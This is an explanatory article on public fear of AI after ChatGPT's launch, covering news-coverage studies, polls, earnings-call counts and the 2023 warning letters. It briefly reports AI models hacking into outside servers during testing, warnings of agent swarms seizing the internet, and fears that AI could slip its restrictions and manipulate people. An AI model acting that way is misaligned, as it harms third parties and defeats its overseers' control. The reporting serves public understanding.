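# Public fear of AI after ChatGPT, and how industry leaders' warnings were read

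## ChatGPT's launch and the kinds of harm people feared

On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. In the four years that followed, attention to artificial intelligence (AI) rose sharply, many people told pollsters that they feared its effects on society, and some of the executives and researchers who build it warned that it could do grave harm or even end humanity. Some people have taken those warnings as honest concern, while others have seen them as advertising for a powerful product or a bid for regulation that would benefit the companies already ahead.

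### What OpenAI released

Most people had used AI for years before 2022 without thinking much about it. It did narrow jobs inside other products, such as filtering email and ranking search results. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, also existed, but mainly developers and researchers used them. ChatGPT let anyone use one for free through a text box on a website. People could ask for a poem or for help with broken code, and then ask a follow-up question. ChatGPT became the best-known example of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or sound on request.

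The technology was less new than the public reaction might suggest. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT in its launch post as a "research preview" and a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. The two were trained in mostly the same way. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked different answers to the same message from best to worst, and the developers used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. The developers then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

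OpenAI illustrated ChatGPT's improvement over InstructGPT with a trick request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote a cheerful account of the visit. ChatGPT wrote that Columbus died in 1506, then described a hypothetical visit anyway. Because OpenAI chose the example, it doesn't measure how much the model improved.

This sort of training favours answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate a false answer highly. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged problems behind two lasting worries about AI, false information and prejudice. It said that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that the reward stage of training had no source of truth to check them against. It also warned that the chatbot would sometimes comply with harmful requests or show bias.

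ChatGPT spread very fast, though some of the well-known early figures are less certain than others. Fortune (2023) reported one million users within five days. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and, according to Hu (2023) in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, judged it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, checked the one-million figure and the growth record for the research group AI Impacts. The only source he could find for the first million was a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in promoting the product, but Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it. He found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster than ChatGPT, but still considered ChatGPT's growth an outlier.

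Later counts come from OpenAI, which announced on 31 July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, that it had passed one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). That total included its other products, such as the programming tool Codex. By early December 2026, the company put ChatGPT alone at about 1.2 billion weekly users, with more than 100 million paying subscriptions (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). An outside estimate of monthly users can't be compared directly with a company's count of weekly users, but no plausible correction would make the audience small. Many of the people pollsters asked about AI in these years had presumably tried it themselves.

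On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that it offered to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the release as part of an increasingly heated competition among technology companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. In the same announcement, the company conceded that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation and that GPT-4 still invented facts. It also said that it had asked more than 50 experts to try to make the model misbehave. They included specialists in cybersecurity, biological risk and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

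### The companies and the people

Several people recur in the arguments that followed. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and heads its successor, Google DeepMind, which is Google's main AI laboratory. Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook, for about a decade. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who also worked at Google until 2023, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal did much of the early research on neural networks, the learning systems that all these products use.

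"Industry leaders" means the executives, founders and senior researchers of companies that build AI, including those who recently left. This includes Hinton but not Bengio, who has worked mainly in universities, though the two are often named together.

### How large a harm

People who say they fear AI may have different events in mind. *Present harms* are those already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, fraud, false information, bias and loss of privacy. For example, an office worker might lose a job because the employer bought a chatbot, or a patient might act on a confidently worded but false medical answer.

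A *societal-scale risk* is a danger large enough to disrupt a whole society, whether or not it could end humanity. For example, ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported Amodei's September 2026 warning that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Such a failure could stop banks and hospitals from working across a country without threatening humanity's survival.

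*Extinction risk* is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. This is stricter than what people usually mean by doomsday. ABC7 New York described one scenario in which criminals use AI to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. That would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but it would not be extinction because some people would survive.

Many of the extinction scenarios involve *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. A single system that was a better chemist, programmer and negotiator than anyone alive would qualify, but a chess program that beats every living player is too narrow. Superintelligence is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose label for AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual work. In the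 usual account of how AGI leads to superintelligence, a system good enough at AI research designs a better system, which then designs an even better one. The engineered disease scenario requires only a capable AI assistant and a malicious user, so a person can doubt that superintelligence is coming and still worry about mass death.

Finally, *p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Speakers differ on what counts as doom and the period the estimate covers, and these differences can change the figure substantially. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a separate 15% chance that people survive under the permanent control of machines, their p(doom) is 5% if doom means extinction and 20% if it means either outcome. The time span matters as much. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to a little under 10% over ten years and about 53%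 over seventy-five. A p(doom) given without a definition or time span is good evidence that the speaker takes the danger seriously, but readers can't infer much from it about exactly what the speaker expects.

### Misuse and loss of control

We can sort the dangers by size, or by whether a person or the system itself would cause them.

*Misuse* occurs when a user wants to do harm and the system does roughly what the user wants. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. It had not caught everyone in time. In 2025, it reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

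*Loss of control* means that a system takes actions its developers or users did not ask for, and in the worst case they cannot stop it. Nobody has to intend any harm. Small cases came to light in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents are therefore solid evidence that current systems can go well beyond an assigned task, but weaker evidence of how they behave with every safeguard in place. Journalists often write that such a system "went rogue". ABC7 New York explained that this means only that the AI took action beyond its task,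 which leaves open whether it had anything like a wish to rebel.

Misuse of AI and loss of control over it could each cause small or large harms. A malicious user with a capable enough assistant might kill millions, while a system outside its developers' control might only break into one company's servers. A company can respond to misuse by restricting what users can do, as Anthropic did when it tightened the limits on biological research in its latest models. Such limits do little if the model itself behaves harmfully, which calls for testing, containment and perhaps slower development.

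Job loss fits neither description, because an employer who replaces staff with a chatbot breaks no law and the chatbot works as its makers intended. Someone who mainly fears unemployment could listen to a long debate about terrorists and runaway machines without hearing that fear discussed.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than ChatGPT. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester, Alan Turing (1951) expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines because they would be afraid for their jobs. He also suggested the more extreme possibility that such machines would at some stage take control, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He credited this idea to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

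Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained in more detail how machines could cause harm. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with checkers programs that learned to beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He argued that learning machines can therefore outdo their designers in ways the designers do not foresee. They also work faster than people can follow, he wrote, so their operators may not know when to switch them off until it is too late. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a graver example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear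 war from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener's remedy was to be quite sure in advance that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

In most of Wiener's examples, the machine pursues exactly the objective that people gave it, and the damage comes from a badly chosen objective combined with slow human reactions. Alignment researchers still worry about this combination. ABC7 New York slightly overstated his warning when it summarised him as saying that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans could not stop them.

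By January 2015 the concern had reached the people who would later lead the industry. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter by 11 January, and thousands more people signed later. The list of prominent signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Hassabis, LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Musk, five of the seven people introduced above. The letter is mild. It dwells on the possible end of disease and poverty, mentions "potential pitfalls" without describing any, and calls for more research, stating that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People could sign it without believing that AI might cause extinction, so a signature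 from 2015 is weak evidence of what the signatory thought about extinction then or later.

The industry cannot have invented the fear of AI to market its products, since Turing and Wiener had no chatbot to sell and the 2015 letter came almost eight years before ChatGPT. Companies may still have found the fear useful once they had a product.

After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, discussion of AI's dangers moved from lectures and specialist letters into daily news and opinion polls. In 2023, researchers and executives signed new letters that were much blunter than the earlier ones. How many people were afraid, and did they fear for their jobs or their lives? How much of that fear came from industry leaders' warnings? And why did people who were building AI as fast as they could keep warning that it might be a catastrophe?

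## How far attention to AI rose among the press, the public and companies

Attention is how much people say or hear about AI, and alarm is the share of that which concerns danger. The two can change independently. Suppose a newspaper goes from 10 articles a month about AI to 100, and 40% mention a danger both before and after the increase. Alarm is unchanged, but readers see ten times as many articles that mention danger, and some may conclude that the danger itself has grown.

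### Popular news sites

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles that 18 of the most visited English-language news sites published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch. Eight of the sites were American, five British and five Indian, and they ranged from the BBC and CNN to the *Daily Mail* and *People*. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles whose text did not mention AI, 5,846 articles remained, with 49,120 sentences about AI.

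The sites in the sample published an average of 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it, a little over six times as many. The paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold, which doesn't match these counts. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while the Indian sites' coverage grew about tenfold from very little. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the six months before the launch. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so much of the new coverage was about AI more generally.

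To measure alarm, the researchers used *semantic frames*, which are standard descriptions of a kind of situation and the roles that people and things play in it. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" triggers a frame called Warning, in which the artists are the speaker and the use of AI-generated images is the topic. A program labelled all 49,120 sentences and found about 420,000 frames. The researchers then picked out 19 frames connected with danger, including those for risk, weapons, theft and deception.

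Media researchers often use "frame" more broadly, to mean a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, its cause, who is to blame and what to do about it. The program could detect only that someone was warning about something, so people had to read the sentences to learn more.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. This increase somewhat overstates the change in tone, because the later articles also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave the program more sentences to search for danger. The share of all frames that related to danger, which avoids this problem, rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, or by about a quarter.

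Regular visitors to these sites would have seen more articles with a danger-related frame mainly because the sites published more about AI. Based on the monthly averages, about 50 articles a month contained such a frame before the launch and about 377 did afterwards. If the share of articles with such a frame had stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been about 317. More than four-fifths of the increase therefore came from growth in coverage, and the rest from a rise in that share.

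### Which dangers the articles named

Some sentences with danger-related frames present AI as the remedy rather than the threat, such as a sentence about software that catches fraudsters. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 randomly chosen sentences with these frames, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after it. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other, who agreed with the first on more than three-quarters of the sentences, put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. This shift is stronger evidence of rising alarm than the modest increase in danger-related frames.

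Much of the shift came from present harms linked to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse. Deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) had worried journalists throughout the year. ChatGPT added worries about cheating in school exams and more sophisticated email fraud, and some articles reported that talking to chatbots had harmed people's mental health.

Sentences that mentioned the risks or dangers of AI without explaining them also became more common, rising from 13% to 28% of the sample in one reader's judgement and from 16% to 30.5% in the other's. People could easily take "the dangers of AI" to mean unemployment or human extinction, depending on what they already feared.

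News coverage showed less sign of a turn towards extinction. The share of frames triggered by words for warning tripled, and the share for risky situations nearly doubled, but the shares for catastrophe, killing and weapons showed no statistically significant change. The share of articles on popular news sites that mentioned artificial general intelligence was about 1.9% both before and after the launch, though the number rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the second.

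The articles also gave more space to people in authority. Frames for statements, which mostly come from quotations and citations, made up a larger share of all frames, as did frames for leadership, which are identified by words such as "CEO". Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that this worsened the existing dominance of industry's view in news about AI. Their data support this only weakly, because they did not examine who made the statements, and the leadership frame covers presidents and lawmakers as well as executives.

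### What the news counts leave open

The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT caused any of these changes. Some growth might have happened without it, since image generators had already attracted coverage in the summer of 2022. The sociologist Lilla Vicsek said in comments published by Corvinus University of Budapest that ChatGPT "broke through at a moment when media attention towards AI was rising again". The year of data also includes the public warnings that researchers and executives issued in spring 2023. The program counted a warning whenever a news site reported that an expert had warned about AI, so part of the apparent alarm in the press may be accurate reporting of other people's alarm.

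The sample may also exaggerate the growth, because the researchers found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They doubted that this had seriously distorted the results. A separate count by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) supports at least the timing. It found 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025, with peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024.

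Ryazanov and colleagues also excluded sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which may matter more to politicians and executives than the free sites do. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by analyzing three high-profile American dailies. Their coverage was generally cautious and emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures, so the elite papers do not seem to have focused much more on distant catastrophe than the popular sites did. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who developed or sold it.

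### Opinion pages and education coverage

Most research on AI in the news concerns the English-speaking world, according to *The coverage of AI in the news media*, a review of 55 studies published between 2020 and 2025. One exception is *Setting the AI Agenda*, for which Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three academics classified each article by whether its central argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete, present problems, while long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

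Thirty-two articles had no central argument about risk, 31 dealt with short-term risks and 11 with long-term risks. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, with the largest growth in those about short-term risks. One article on short-term risks argued that police facial recognition was unreliable because of racial bias in its training data. One on long-term risks accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

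Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, about twice as many as any other group. No politician, computer scientist or person from a non-governmental organisation made long-term risk their main subject, and the computer scientists mostly wrote about short-term risks. Those who did focus on long-term risk tended to work in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and economics, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles.

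The numbers are small, and opinion pages reflect what editors chose to print as well as what people wanted to argue. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Other members of the team classified those two, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but she had still publicly taken a side on the question the team was studying.

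For *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) searched the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and Britain's *The Economist* for articles published up to 20 May 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT. Of the 91 results, 55 contained a word connected with education, such as "student" or "essay". Pedersen uses "AI hype" to mean exaggerated language about AI, which can express dread as well as awe.

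Pedersen and a research assistant then looked for four themes in the 55 articles. The most common was astonishment at how much ChatGPT could do, which appeared in 27 articles. Nineteen expressed vulnerability, fear or a sense of existential risk, 18 raised job losses, and six described the software as though it were human. Variations of the word "cheat" appeared 53 times in the *Globe and Mail* articles alone.

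In Pedersen's count of articles mentioning ChatGPT, wonder was more common than dread, though many articles contained both. One columnist she cites predicted that AI could save the planet. Her count can't show that alarm increased after ChatGPT's release, because there were no earlier articles mentioning it to compare. It also puts every kind of fear into one category, so an article about students' anxieties and one about the end of civilisation could count equally. The study is better evidence of how fears accumulate. For example, praise for what a chatbot can write easily leads to the thought that it could replace the person who used to write it.

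### Searches and public awareness

Search data, unlike news coverage, give some idea of what people wanted to know. Ryazanov and colleagues examined Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and described public interest after ChatGPT's launch as several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher than in the preceding year. The surge was real, but the size of the multiple means little, because the study used Google Trends, which shows searches relative to a peak instead of counting them, and almost nobody had a reason to type "ChatGPT" before it existed. Many of those searching probably just wanted to find the website.

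The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults since 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. The share answering "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported 48% in February 2026, but Pew had removed a short introduction to the question, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not perfectly comparable. Over the same period, the share who had heard at least a little rose from 85% to 96%.

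Public awareness of AI grew much more gradually than news coverage. It rose by seven percentage points a year for three years, and was still rising long after the first burst of articles. Awareness grew most among young adults. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose from a third in 2022 to 62% in 2025. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose by 13 points to 32%.

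Elsewhere, fewer people felt well informed about AI. HispanicAd's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) summarised a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 34% had heard a lot about AI and a median of 14% had heard nothing.

Someone can hear a lot about AI without finding it frightening. In 2026, Pew also asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. This suggests that by 2026 far more people associated AI with a product they could use than with a killer robot. Only 4% expressed a negative view of AI, but the question asked for a technology, not an opinion, so this doesn't measure how many people were worried.

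### What companies talked about

Companies reacted quickly to ChatGPT, and at first their alarm was about competition rather than what the product might do to society. According to a news report that Ryazanov and colleagues quote, the *New York Times* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to Google's search business. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

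Earnings calls show how the interest spread to other companies. On these calls, executives present quarterly results to investors and answer analysts' questions. The financial data company FactSet searches the call transcripts of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) found that the term “AI” came up on 337 of the 498 calls held between 15 March and 11 June 2026. That was 68% of them and the highest number in at least ten years. Its five-year and ten-year averages imply about 42 calls a quarter between roughly 2016 and 2021.

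The increase happened over time. The table combines the latest figures with earlier counts by Butters and FactSet for the quarters they reported.

| Results for | S&P 500 calls that mentioned "AI" |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 214 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 212 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 212 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 210 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 292 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 306 |
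| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 334 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 337 |

In early 2025, FactSet's count of company calls that mentioned AI was no higher than a year before. It then rose by 82 in a single quarter, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, so the initial excitement over the chatbot can't explain all of the corporate attention. The counts don't show what caused this second rise. By 2026, AI came up on 92% of calls by financial companies, close to the 97% for information technology companies.

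The number of earnings calls that mentioned AI barely rose in early 2026, from 334 to 337, but this count doesn't show how often AI came up on each call. In August, the finance newsletter Daily Chartbook reported that AI mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls outside the technology sector were about 2.7 times the previous year's level (*AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology*, 2026).

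These counts combine hopeful and fearful mentions of AI, so an executive who promises that AI will cut costs adds as much to the total as one who worries that it will destroy the business. At least some of the mentions were hopeful. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mentioned AI when discussing productivity improvements, even though AI's effects were not clear in aggregate economic data.

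Executives may also bring up AI because they think investors like to hear about it. Butters found that shares in companies that mentioned AI on their calls had risen by an average of 12.7% between the end of March and June 2026, compared with 2.6% for the others. But since the end of 2025, the median company that mentioned AI had gained 5.5%, slightly less than the 6.2% for the median company that did not. The average gain over that period was still higher among companies that mentioned AI, probably because a few very successful ones pulled it up.

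Annual filings can show more about what worries a company, because US securities rules require listed companies to describe the main risks to their investors. Those worries are still mostly commercial. A company might list AI as a risk because a competitor could build a better product, a chatbot could give customers false information, or a new law could raise its costs. It also has a legal reason to be thorough, since investors who lose money may sue over a risk it didn't disclose. A company can therefore list AI as a risk without its directors believing that AI threatens anyone's life.

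## What industry leaders said the danger was

Counting danger words can't show what a speaker thought was wrong or wanted people to do about it. That requires looking at frames in the broader sense. *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example was American news coverage of the cold war, in which journalists presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the solution.

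A frame doesn't need all four parts, and Entman argued that what it leaves out can influence an audience as much as what it includes. To show how much selection matters, he described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two responses. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of none), only 22% chose it.

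The main warnings about AI from 2023 to 2026 differ widely on what the problem is, what causes it, who is responsible and what should be done, and some leave out the last two.

### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The letter presented the problem as a series of questions. Should people let machines fill the media with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate away every job, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation?

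The letter put present harms next to dangers to civilisation as a whole, though it didn't use the word "extinction". People who feared unemployment or a machine takeover could both find their worry in it.

The signatories blamed the danger on an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They also objected to leaving decisions about such systems to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to build them. The signatories quoted this and said that point had been reached.

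The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media.

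The pause addressed some of these worries better than others. It would have delayed a more powerful successor to GPT-4, but people could have kept using GPT-4 to write propaganda. Watermarks and liability rules dealt with that problem more directly, but the pause was the most prominent demand.

Few of the people who could have ordered a pause signed the letter, so it was mostly a warning about industry leaders from people who didn't run the leading laboratories. According to Communications of the ACM, the signatories included Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018. Altman did not sign, and neither did the chief executives of Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

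A signature on the open letter is also weak evidence of which danger a person had in mind. Bengio said he signed because "machines can now converse with us and pretend to be human beings", which is a worry about deception. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. It also said some people had maliciously added false names before the official release, and that it had since tightened its checks.

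The laboratories did not pause.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the letter, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google after more than a decade. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted him as saying he left so he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google".

Hinton's warning attracted attention partly because he had changed his mind. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to it and would become far more intelligent, and he asked how humans would survive that.

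Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that Geoffrey Hinton's immediate concern was largely about misuse, in the form of a flood of fake text, pictures and videos that ordinary people could not tell from real ones. He also feared a later loss of control, in which AI systems might get around their restrictions and manipulate people, having learned how from the ways humans manipulate each other.

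Hinton is often quoted as putting the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) linked that estimate to his departure, but he gave the percentages later. He was vaguer at the time. When CBS News asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable".

He was also reluctant to blame anyone. He had left Google so that he could speak freely, but he said the company had acted responsibly. He explained why he was frightened, but gave listeners little idea of what they could do. He thought scientists should make sure they could control AI before expanding it further, but MIT Sloan reported that he also worried that people would probably be unable to limit its development.

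### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word warning called the *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put this danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

This time the industry's leaders signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, and executives from Microsoft and Google. Altman had told a Senate hearing two weeks earlier that the technology could go "quite wrong". Hinton, Bengio, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

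In a short preamble, the organisers said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They hoped to make it common knowledge that many experts shared these concerns, meaning that each expert would know the others were worried, and that the others knew this too. A researcher who thinks she alone fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and a public list of names removes that reason.

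The statement contains one of the four parts of a frame and perhaps some of another. It names a problem, extinction, far more bluntly than the pause letter had. It gives no cause, so a signatory might have been thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus, a superintelligence that escaped control or a war between countries with AI weapons. It also doesn't identify who is responsible, saying only that the risk comes "from AI". It calls reducing that risk a "global priority" without saying what anyone should do.

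The statement's vagueness was partly deliberate. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a longer letter. An executive who opposed a pause could sign it, and so could an academic who thought a six-month pause was far too short. The statement is therefore good evidence that its signatories took the risk of extinction seriously, but almost no evidence of what they were prepared to do about it.

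The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) noted that the signatories had not specified what might become extinct. They plainly meant humans, since the press release refers to a possible threat to human existence. The signatories had endorsed only the sentence itself, but Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added some of the missing detail in the release. He called for new institutions and for the sort of international cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war, and he mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems.

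The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helped frame AI as a problem for governments. People expect governments to prevent both, usually by working together, and neither is normally the fault of a company that sells a product. If the organisers had compared AI with an unsafe medicine or a badly designed aircraft, readers might have thought first of the manufacturer and asked why it was still selling the product.

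### Dissent within the field

Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers who thought these warnings did not hold the manufacturers responsible enough. The first source cited in the pause letter was *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype".

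Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell said the danger was harm that was already happening. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make their products, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and making public information less reliable, and a few people were gaining too much power. They blamed the profit motive and held the companies responsible: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to blame the machine.

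They therefore argued that regulators should make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' outputs.

This frame is fuller than Hinton's or the one-sentence statement's because it covers all four parts, but it is less fair to the pause letter. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but its first question concerned propaganda, and it asked for liability when AI causes harm. Their criticism was stronger on labour and data, which the letter did not mention. They also attributed the letter's focus to *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Longtermism may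 explain the institute's interest in extinction, but that is not evidence that extinction is unlikely.

The AI Snake Oil newsletter's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that misinformation, safety and effects on jobs were real risks, but argued that the pause letter misdescribed them.

Bender later restated the case with the sociologist Alex Hanna, this time against the extinction statement. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they argued that the real threat was harm such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care, and that extinction was a fantasy that distracted regulators from it. They argued this partly on the grounds that language models could not understand or reason and worked like "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toy that gives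 random answers to questions. That part of the argument has held up poorly, since by 2026 AI models were solving open problems in mathematics. The rest still holds, because a person arrested after a false facial match suffers the same harm regardless of what chatbots can do.

Yann LeCun, who was at Meta during the 2023 warnings and later founded AMI Labs, also dismissed the risk of extinction from AI, but for different reasons. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", whereas the Statement on AI Risk had listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

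Amodei described the reasoning behind this view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. According to this position, which he understood to be LeCun's, AI won't do anything dangerous unprompted because its makers will train it to do what people ask. Likewise, nobody fears that a robot vacuum cleaner will turn to murder, since there is nowhere for the impulse to come from. This is an opponent's summary, so LeCun might put it differently, but it identifies a real disagreement about whether a system can develop harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

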